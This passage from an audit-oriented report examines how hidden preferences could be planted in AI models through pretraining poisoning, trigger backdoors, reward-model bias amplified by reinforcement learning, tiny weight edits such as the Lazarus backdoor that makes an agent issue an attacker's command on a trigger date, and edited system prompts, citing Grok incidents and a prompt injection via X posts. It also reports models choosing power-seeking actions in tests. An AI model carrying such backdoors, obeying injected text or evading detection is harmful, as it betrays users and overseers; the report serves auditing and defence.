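The researchers had each model continue test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is low for coherent text and very high for random tokens. A rise of 50 with the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and 250 planted documents produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size. In a second experiment, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the trigger made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

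Neither behaviour is a value, because a value affects the model's answers in situations that nobody listed in advance, and here the model only had to link one phrase to one kind of output. The phrase was also absent from ordinary text, so nothing else in the corpus contradicted the link. That may be why adding more ordinary text made so little difference. A planted opinion about printers would have to compete with everything else on the web about printers, and a loyalty as complex as the one to a politician would probably need many more examples still.

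DFRLab overstates the experiment's findings when it says that 250 documents are enough to compromise the answers of highly capable models and that full retraining is the only remedy. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

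### A brand preference without a trigger

Zhang and colleagues tested something close to the printer case. They planted conversations in which the assistant always preferred one of two products, such as HP printers over Epson printers. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were planted. They then trained the models as assistants on clean demonstrations and preference data. Models of every size still leaned towards the planted choices.

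That is 100 million planted tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues used. The test was also narrow. It checked only whether the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" than to the same sentence with the names reversed. A model could pass that test and still recommend a mix of brands when asked an open question.

Graf and colleagues ran a similar test with three pairs of companies and found that the preference mostly faded after supervised fine-tuning. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text that made up 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after fine-tuning. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Each score was based on only 20 held-out questions per pair of companies, so a difference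 of two or three points may be noise.

Their figures also suggest that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the corpus, even without a trigger. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and its preference rose by 9.5 points before fine-tuning. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 at a rate of 0.001%, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. If this held for bigger models, a printer company wouldn't need to plant more text as corpora grew. But ordinary web pages seldom compare the same two companies, so little other text may have counteracted the planted text in this test.

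It isn't clear why the preference lasted in one study and mostly faded in the other, though the fine-tuning data and the companies both differed. Behaviour tied to a trigger seems more likely to last. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and did so more strongly in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters. This is possibly because ordinary fine-tuning data never contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour. But when Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, standard safety training removed any measurable effect on safety.

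### Text about AI

The strongest evidence that pretraining can shift a model's broad dispositions comes from work on how models expect an AI to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) worried that models read a great deal about scheming machines and then behave the same way. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. They left one corpus unchanged and used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from another. They added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations to the other two, making up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

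Each model then answered 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival at people's expense. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first group of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios in the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
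| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the bad ones had a small effect that didn't. The results come from multiple-choice answers by fairly weak models, with one training run per corpus, so they are better evidence of what a model predicts an assistant would choose than of what it would do with real tools.

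Fine-tuning on demonstrations and preferences reduced the differences but did not erase them. When instructed in the system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the unfiltered one, so anyone who had planted those documents to corrupt it would have achieved the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

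The timing of the data also mattered. Developers often end pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on higher-quality text. Adding 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI in the last 1% of base-model training produced a finished assistant that chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many tokens were spread throughout training. Some mixtures with text about badly behaved AI, added late, also raised the rate of bad actions, and the increase lasted through fine-tuning.

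A developer could use the same stage to teach a model about itself, with documents that describe its name, its maker and how it treats users. A model trained on statements about how an assistant behaves can start to behave that way, even if no document demonstrates the behavior. If the documents repeatedly said, in varied wording, that the assistant trusts a particular printer company, they would contain a value directive in plain words. Tice and colleagues wrote about AI systems in general, so how strongly a model would respond to documents about itself is less certain.

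Late changes can also be abrupt. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes a model that switched its answer from "puck" to "ball" after continued pretraining on false statements. When all the training text was false, a visible shift appeared after only about 100,000 tokens. These statements concerned facts, and preferences may not change as abruptly, but an auditor with closely spaced checkpoints could at least look for when a model's answers changed.

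### Changing the filter instead of the text

The blocklist experiment is the best available evidence for the insider's route, because it lowered the bad-action rate from 45% to 31% without adding text from outside the corpus. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the researchers replaced them with other text from the same corpus.

Something similar could happen with printers. Suppose a share f of the pages that judge the favoured company are positive, and a filter removes a share c of the negative ones. The positive share becomes

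f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

If pages about the company are evenly split between positive and negative, and the filter removes half of the negative ones, the positive share rises from 50% to 67%. Every remaining page gives its author's real opinion, so an auditor who read only the finished corpus would think the company was popular.

This route also avoids most of the uncertainty an outsider faces from having little control over crawling, filtering or later training. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite planted text, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived, but the signal in gibberish documents like those Souly and colleagues used did not survive. An outsider could still try cheaply and often, and might need only one success. But an outsider can't easily aim for a particular strength of preference in a particular product unless a second person reinforces it at a later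 stage.

### State-linked websites and what chatbots repeat

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to plant text for chatbots. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that its main goal was to influence chatbots. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* infers the same goal from the websites. They have no search function, many of them scroll badly, and few people seem to read them, so their likely audience is crawlers. This is decent evidence that the network was meant to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show that it did.

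A chatbot that repeats a website's claim may have learned it in training, or may have copied it from a web search it ran while answering. The second route, called retrieval, leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can stop it by blocking the website, and a log of the search would show which page the chatbot used.

Much of the public evidence concerns retrieval. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticises that report for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. For the study, researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots in Manchester and Bern in April 2025. Of 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda website, almost always when the question matched a story that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers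 blame these gaps in coverage, which they call data voids, and find little sign of successful manipulation.

Their results do count against a large effect by either route at that time. But the chatbots they tested could search the web, so the study can't establish what was in the weights. Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes more recent research in a Euronews report, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, but that research can't establish this either, because a chatbot that cites a page has usually found it in a search.

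To test whether Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorized propaganda, DFRLab gave it the opening of known articles and checked whether it continued them word for word. The model continued a 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost exactly. The article was about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster.

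Other campaigns left no such trace. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Many articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, never entered the archive because the crawler couldn't load their text. About 40,000 English-language Pravda pages had entered by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier, but the Llama model's training data ended in December 2023, too early to include most of them. This test therefore can't show whether the Pravda network has changed any model's weights. The RT result shows that the model memorised an article, but not that it adopted the article's point of view.

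*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) combines six studies, including a search for state-coordinated media in open training corpora, pretraining experiments and tests of commercial models. In the cross-national comparison, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The pretraining experiments matter because this comparison is correlational, and countries with little media freedom differ from others in many other ways.

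A government that controls its newspapers to influence its citizens also changes the text that crawlers collect, whether or not any official has thought about AI. Waight and colleagues call this "institutional influence", and they mostly describe this rather than tampering. An auditor who read only the web pages couldn't tell the resulting bias from one that somebody had planted.

### What a reviewer can check

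Developers can keep the whole corpus. At about four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. But that is far too much text for people to read, and a random sample would almost never include any of 250 particular documents among billions.

The corpus also lacks the most important information about each page. A record may give the web address and crawl date, but it can't show who wrote an anonymous review, whether the printer company paid for it, or whether the writer had chatbots in mind. Graf and colleagues note that current filters mostly judge whole documents and don't separate an article from the comments below it. They suggest treating articles and comments differently and comparing copies of a page from different crawls. If developers kept labels for comments and crawl dates, an auditor who found a suspicious run of praise could at least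 check whether it all appeared in comments in the same month.

The filter rules and mixing weights are far easier to review. They may be a few thousand lines of code and a table of sources, and version-control software records who changed each line and when. An auditor can search a blocklist for printer-review sites, or use the weights to calculate how many times the model trained on each source and ask about any unusual counts.

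The quality filter is an exception because it is a trained model, and its weights are as unreadable as any other model's. An auditor can run it on pairs of pages that differ only in the brand name and compare the scores. The auditor can also count positive and negative pages about the company before and after filtering, but this requires the rejected pages, which developers have little reason to keep. The original Common Crawl release can be downloaded again, but there may be no second copy of licensed books or a private crawl.

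A complete record includes any data the developer added itself, such as rewritten pages and midtraining documents, along with the prompts used to generate them. The late data mixture Tice and colleagues used probably held around 700,000 synthetic documents, too many for a person to read but few enough for a language model to summarise. Forethought recommends extra caution with data a developer generates midway through training, and suggests using it only if someone has tracked and vetted its origin.

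To check that the declared filters were the ones used, an auditor can run them on the same raw pages and compare the output with the stored corpus. Showing that the finished model was trained on that corpus also requires a tamper-proof record made during training. A Forethought author suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies weren't yet keeping such records.

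## Reward-model weights and direct changes to weights

Reward models can also inherit leanings from the pretraining corpus. Developers usually build a reward model by copying an existing language model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and training the result on preference labels. Whatever the language model learned from the corpus about printer companies is therefore in the reward model before this training starts.

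The labeling guideline describes what the developer wanted labelers to reward. The reward model's actual criteria come from its earlier training and the labels together, and are encoded in billions of weights. There is no written record of these criteria because nobody knows exactly what they are.

Suppose an auditor finds that a reward model gives higher scores to answers naming the favoured printer company. The model may have learned this preference from slanted labels, someone may have altered or replaced the model after training, or it may have inherited the preference from its base model without anyone intending it.

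### Leanings inherited from the base model

The best evidence for inheritance comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had used this method on two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored versions of "Freedom".

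Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Before any instruction training, the original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

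Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same labels and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, and even then a gap remained between each of these models and one built on Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

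These experiments measured broad themes, which many ordinary comparisons probably touch on. An inherited preference for one brand of office printer might last much longer, because very few comparisons concern office printers, but the experiments didn't test this.

Reward models also give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). A developer who uses a reward model to choose among answers from several models could therefore unintentionally pass on the habits of one of them.

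Such a leaning can be hard to trace. In an earlier political audit, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The researchers then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, after removing explicitly political examples. The left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, although the preference reversed on some topics, including taxes.

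Fulay and colleagues couldn't identify the source. Later work makes inheritance a plausible explanation, but all their new reward models came from one family of base models, so the experiment couldn't separate the base model's influence from the data's. An auditor should expect some leanings even in a reward model that nobody has tampered with.

### How a small bonus becomes a large preference

A reward model's leaning matters because reinforcement learning can amplify it. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x. Training looks for a new model π that maximises

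E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(x,y)] is the average score of the new model's answers. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over those answers, and measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one. The penalty β sets how much that movement costs. The best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. Nothing in training can change the first term, and the KL in the other is zero only when π equals π*. (Christian and colleagues give the same formula, but their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.)

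For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the answers are equally good and the reward model adds a bonus b for naming the favoured company, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of exp(b/β). With b = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the factor is e², so even odds become about 7.4 to 1. The table shows the effect of the same bonus at other values of β, starting from two or four equally likely companies.

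| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Share rises from 50% to | Share rises from 25% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 62% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99% | 98% |

A bonus of 0.1 corresponds to labelers choosing the favoured company in only 52.5% of close comparisons. If they chose it 60% of the time, the bonus would be about 0.41, and at β = 0.05 the odds would reach roughly 3,300 to 1.

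The formula describes the result of training to the optimum, but real training usually stops earlier. Developers may also rescale the scores first, which changes the size of the bonus relative to β. Someone could also lower β, turning a harmless leaning into a strong preference without changing the reward model. An auditor therefore needs the training settings as well as the reward model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a seemingly accidental case in ChatGPT, which had begun to mention goblins more often with successive releases. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't, and found that a reward signal meant to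 encourage the Nerdy personality had consistently favoured the answers containing those words. This is OpenAI's own account, and the figures don't show how much extra reward those answers received.

### Scoring answers that differ only in the company named

OpenAI compared answers that its model had already produced, which may have differed in other ways besides goblins. An auditor who has the reward model can write better-matched pairs:

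1. Write prompts that ask for a choice between two similar printers and include all the relevant specifications.
2. Write an answer recommending one, then copy it and change only the company's name.
3. Score both answers and subtract the rival's score from the favoured company's.
4. Average the differences over many prompts.
5. Do the same with pairs of companies that nobody suspects.

The specifications in the prompt should make both answers equally accurate. Otherwise "its toner is cheap" might be true of one company and false of the other, and the reward model would be right to score the answers differently. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same precaution in tests of language models, swapping names only in sentences that already contain everything needed to classify them.

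This takes far less data than searching the labels. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average bonus of 0.1, compared with about 3,140 close comparisons for the label search. The auditor can also write as many pairs about printers as needed, while the label file may contain only a few.

The control pairs matter because company names are never quite interchangeable. A reward model might give higher scores to famous names, or to names that appear often in well-written reviews. If swapping the names of two rivals with no suspected advantage typically changes the score by 0.1, a difference of 0.1 for the favoured company is not unusual.

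An answer that names no company is another useful control. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares how language models vote on a motion when it is attributed to a party and when no party is named. For printers, this kind of comparison would help distinguish a bonus for one company from a penalty for its rivals. Human judgments can also serve as a control. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changes one feature of an answer at a time, such as the amount of jargon, and compares the reward model's preference with people's.

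A single average can still hide opposite biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models preferred continuations that went against stereotypes of race and religion but preferred stereotypical ones for gender and profession, so the average was near zero. A reward model could similarly favour a printer company in answers to businesses and penalise it in answers to students, so the auditor should check each kind of prompt separately.

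Comparing raw score differences between reward models doesn't work either, because each model has its own scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez instead compare how often each model scores one version higher than the other. They also found almost no relation between a reward model's score on a standard benchmark and the size of its gender bias (a correlation of −0.09 across 24 models), so a good benchmark result can't replace the paired test.

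### Finding the cause of a tilt

The paired test measures a tilt but doesn't explain it. If the developer kept the labels and the base model, the auditor can retrain the reward model, much as Christian and colleagues trained theirs, and repeat the test. The expected results would be roughly these:

| Cause of the tilt | Retrained on the same labels and base model | Retrained on the same labels and a different base model |
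|---|---|---|
| Slanted labels | Returns | Mostly returns |
| Leaning inherited from the base model | Returns | Shrinks, disappears or reverses |
| Weights altered after training | Doesn't return | Doesn't return |

The causes can occur together, and the new base model may itself favor a printer company, so it would be wise to try more than one base model. If the tilt doesn't return, it could mean either that someone changed the weights or that the labels on file aren't the ones the developer used.

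The test also can't detect an altered reward model that an engineer loaded for part of a training run and then replaced with the approved file. The language model would keep what it had learned, and the archived reward model would pass every test. If the developer saved the answers and scores from the run, the auditor can rescore the answers with the archived file. If that file was used throughout, the scores should match except for small rounding differences. To catch a bonus limited to printers, though, the auditor would have to include answers about printers in the sample.

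### When nobody knows which company to test

All of this assumes that the auditor suspects a printer company. An auditor who doesn't know which party is favoured could test thousands of names. Computing power probably wouldn't be the obstacle, since the entity-based audit produced about 1.9 billion data points across 16 language models. But the auditor would still have to think of the right kinds of party and question, and each additional name raises the chance of a false alarm.

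An auditor can avoid guessing names by having the reward model score every token in the vocabulary. For example, the auditor could use a prompt that asks for the best printer company in one word, then read the highest-scoring answers. This works only for very short answers, and many company names are several tokens long. Christian and colleagues cite searches for high-scoring longer answers that found similar patterns, but those searches can miss the highest-scoring one. The auditor still has to think of asking about printers.

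*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for biases in a reward model without suspecting a particular one first. The researchers took 50 pairs of answers for each reward model, generated possible explanations for the scores, and tested each explanation by changing the answers accordingly. If one prompt in a thousand concerned printers, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of including one. The method also keeps an explanation only when the reward model's scores contradict a clear human preference. People may have no clear preference between two equally good printers, so the search would tend to discard the cases in which the bonus decides the answer.

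A bonus that depends on a trigger is even harder to detect. If a reward model adds 2 points to answers about a company in 1% of prompts and nothing in the rest, the average difference across all prompts is only 0.02 points.

### Changing the deployed model directly

Someone who can write to the finished language model's weights can add hidden values without using a reward model. They can train the model a little further after its last evaluation, edit its weights, or replace the whole file. None of this would appear in the records of the original training.

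In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described a method called Lazarus that plants a hidden behaviour by changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up the network (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, *Lazare, veni foras*). The edited model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular date. It then writes a command that could give an attacker control of the user's computer if the model is working as an agent with access to a terminal.

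The researchers changed seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model, which then predicted the planted command in at least 98.8% of the triggered test cases and in none of the ordinary ones. They measured this on recorded tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often a full attack would succeed. They also edited a 27-billion-parameter model in two ways and compared both versions with the original on tests without the trigger. The original completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks and each edited version completed 37. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so an evaluator would have little reason to suspect an edit from these scores.

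This fixed command, like the gibberish backdoor, is much simpler than a value. The Lazarus experiments don't show whether such a small edit could produce even a preference for one brand.

Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration of the general risk. In 2023, researchers edited an open model to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

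### Comparing the weights with a known original

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights. With both files, this is easy. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* notes that such a comparison can reveal even the smallest changes. If the deployed file is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing hashes is enough.

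Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, criticised Microsoft's suggestion that AI agents could audit weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he objected that the article gave "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs". He apparently meant Microsoft's blog post, because the research paper does publish some rates. In the paper, a purpose-built detector with no original model for comparison flagged 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. Two commercial AI models asked to inspect the files flagged 73% and 56% of the edited ones.

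Kirkwood's objection is still partly valid. The detector's training and test sets contained edits made by the same method to the same three base models, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of edit need testing. As Kirkwood pointed out, a real attacker could also design an edit to evade the detector. False alarms would be a problem at scale too. If one model in a thousand had such an edit, then at the detector's published rates, only about one in 107 flagged models would have been tampered with.

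A comparison with the original model is harder to interpret if the developer has since made legitimate changes. Zeng and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas their edit makes large changes in a few places. That difference would help an auditor find a similar edit, but not tampering done by fine-tuning the model a little longer on answers about printers, because those changes would look like any other fine-tuning.

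In that case the auditor can compare what the two versions answer. Christian and colleagues give a formula for finding the words whose probabilities changed most noticeably:

½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and changed models give to the same word as an answer. If the favoured company's probability rises from 25% to 60%, its score is about 0.37. A nonsense word that goes from one in a billion to one in a million becomes a thousand times more likely but scores only about 0.000003, because both models would almost never write it. The researchers tested the formula on a model they had fine-tuned to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered those words better than the other measures they tried. An auditor can use it without guessing the company, but must ask about printers and include the trigger if the behaviour has one.

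Many companies also compress a model before deploying it, which changes the whole file, so its hash no longer matches the original's. The auditor can check the deployed file by compressing the approved original again with the recorded software and settings. If the process is repeatable, the two compressed files should have the same hash.

An auditor inside the company can tell from the file's hash if someone has replaced the whole model. An outsider would have to send the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the approved model, then compare the answers. This might expose a completely different model, but probably not one as lightly edited as the Lazarus examples.

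### The evidence around an unreadable file

A weight file contains every number the model learned, but nobody can read it, so an auditor has to rely on the records around it.

Earlier checkpoints are the most useful of these, because every comparison described above needs a trusted original. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up only about 140 gigabytes. Developers are probably more likely to delete reward models than language models, since reward models have little use after training. The developer should keep each reward model together with β, any rescaling of its scores, and the hash of the file that the training software actually loaded.

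Signatures help show which files the developer approved. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), says Microsoft is working on cryptographic signatures, checks of models' origins and automated weight analysis for Foundry, its AI platform. But Zeng and colleagues point out that checking a signature on arrival won't reveal later changes. The software that serves the model should therefore check the file's hash every time it loads the file and record the result.

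Access logs can show which account changed a file between one checkpoint and the next. Help Net Security says an attacker could gain write access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so the name in the log may belong to a victim. The logs should also be append-only. Otherwise, an engineer who replaced the reward model for an afternoon could delete the only record of the change.

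## System prompts at inference

The software that serves a model puts other text ahead of the user's message, and the model predicts its answer from all of it. If c is that text and x is the user's message, the model gives an answer y the probability p(y | c, x). Training the model or editing its weights changes p, but a tamperer who can reach only the serving software can still change c. Checking the model's weight file every time it loads doesn't show a developer what c contains.

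### What the model reads besides the question

A commercial assistant may receive any of these along with a question:

| Text | Who supplies it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core system prompt | The developer | When the developer updates the product |
| Tool and feature instructions | The developer | With the features switched on in that session |
| Customer's prompt | A business that builds a product on the model | Whenever that business edits it |
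| User details | The serving software | With each user |
| Search results and documents | Anyone who can publish a page, or whoever owns the files | With each question |
| Reminders and warnings | Routing or safety software | When the software classes a request as risky |

A business that uses a model through an API, the interface that connects other companies' software to the model, doesn't necessarily control all the text that comes before its own prompt. *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, lists prefix prompts that xAI injects for Grok models served through its API. System prompts can also include details about the user. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, reported in December 2024 that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location.

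The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but a model may still obey an instruction in a search result. In February 2025, Willison described a test in which an X user, Fabian Stelzer, put a disguised instruction in posts on the site. When a question contained an unusual keyword from those posts, Grok 3 found them and replied with a haiku praising a company called Glif. Stelzer produced this cruder version of the printer preference without any access to xAI.

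### The quickest channel to use and to reverse

Adding a sentence to the system prompt can measurably change a model's behaviour without any training. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. The New York Times tested Grok as xAI revised its instructions in 2025. According to a summary of the results by the AI news site The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers further right on more than half the questions by July 11, especially those about government and the economy. Most of the changes came from simple edits to the prompt. But Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so a short instruction doesn't give its author complete control.

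Deleting the sentence is just as quick. Someone could add the printer preference for the last week of a sales quarter and then remove it. An auditor arriving a month later would have nothing to examine unless someone had saved the prompt.

### Three changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, Grok 3's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Users noticed because they could get Grok to display its prompt. VentureBeat credits screenshots of the prompt to the X user Wyatt Walls. The Decoder (2025) covered the users' reports and xAI's confirmation on February 23. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. According to Fortune (2025), he added that the employee had come from OpenAI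 and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet."

Screenshots of a chatbot reciting its prompt are weak evidence on their own, because a model can misquote or invent text. Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real, but his statements don't establish how long it had been there or how many answers it affected.

The next change was noticeable without access to the prompt. On May 14, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, such as business software, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. xAI issued a statement the next day, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. According to xAI, someone had bypassed the company's code review at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

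xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

No public record established who made the change or exactly what text they added. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI gave neither a name nor the technical details. Grok's replies included the claim that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but that could have come from posts about the incident. xAI's internal code history and access logs would be better evidence, unless whoever bypassed the review also bypassed those.

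Over the July 4 weekend, xAI updated its published prompts with instructions to treat subjective viewpoints in the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", PolitiFact reports. The second instruction applied only to well-substantiated claims. By this report's definition, these lines were a disclosed policy. Fortune (2025) noted on July 8 that it was unclear whether Musk himself was driving the changes.

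That same day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and users noticed immediately. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" directive that day. Willison's best guess at the time was that the newly published lines had caused the replies.

xAI gave a different explanation late on July 11, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had brought back a set of obsolete instructions, and the bot ran with them for 16 hours before xAI disabled it. The company had tested which lines caused the behaviour and identified three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the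 third to reply like a human and be engaging.

Willison found that these lines weren't in the prompts xAI had published on GitHub. If xAI's explanation is right, the published prompts led outsiders to blame the wrong sentence. The explanation has some support, since Grok 4's prompt still contained the "politically incorrect" line on July 11, apparently without a similar outbreak. But Grok 4 was a different model, and outsiders can't repeat xAI's tests without the obsolete instructions and the version of Grok that received them.

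The prompt alone may also not explain the July incident. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, since developers initially train these models on unfiltered online data. xAI's instructions to its tutors to look for "woke ideology" might have contributed too, but nobody has shown that they did. An auditor would therefore need the training records as well as the prompt.

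### Grok 4 and Musk's views

Days after the MechaHitler episode, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible summary of its reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel". In another user's example, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

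People had reason to suspect the system prompt. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, said that prompt changes had caused similar strange behaviour before. But when Willison asked Grok for its prompt and its search tool's instructions, neither mentioned Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran general searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

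Willison guessed that the model consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify itself as xAI's product and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. As an immediate remedy, it added a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from its own independent analysis. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI had described the behaviour as undesired in an earlier version of the prompt and promised "a fix to the underlying model".

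If xAI's explanation is right, no value directive was involved. The displayed search showed what Grok did, and the readable prompt made one explanation less likely. Only training records, and perhaps experiments on the weights, could show whether training had taught Grok to defer to its owner. Users had access to neither, and xAI had released the model without a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a model release.

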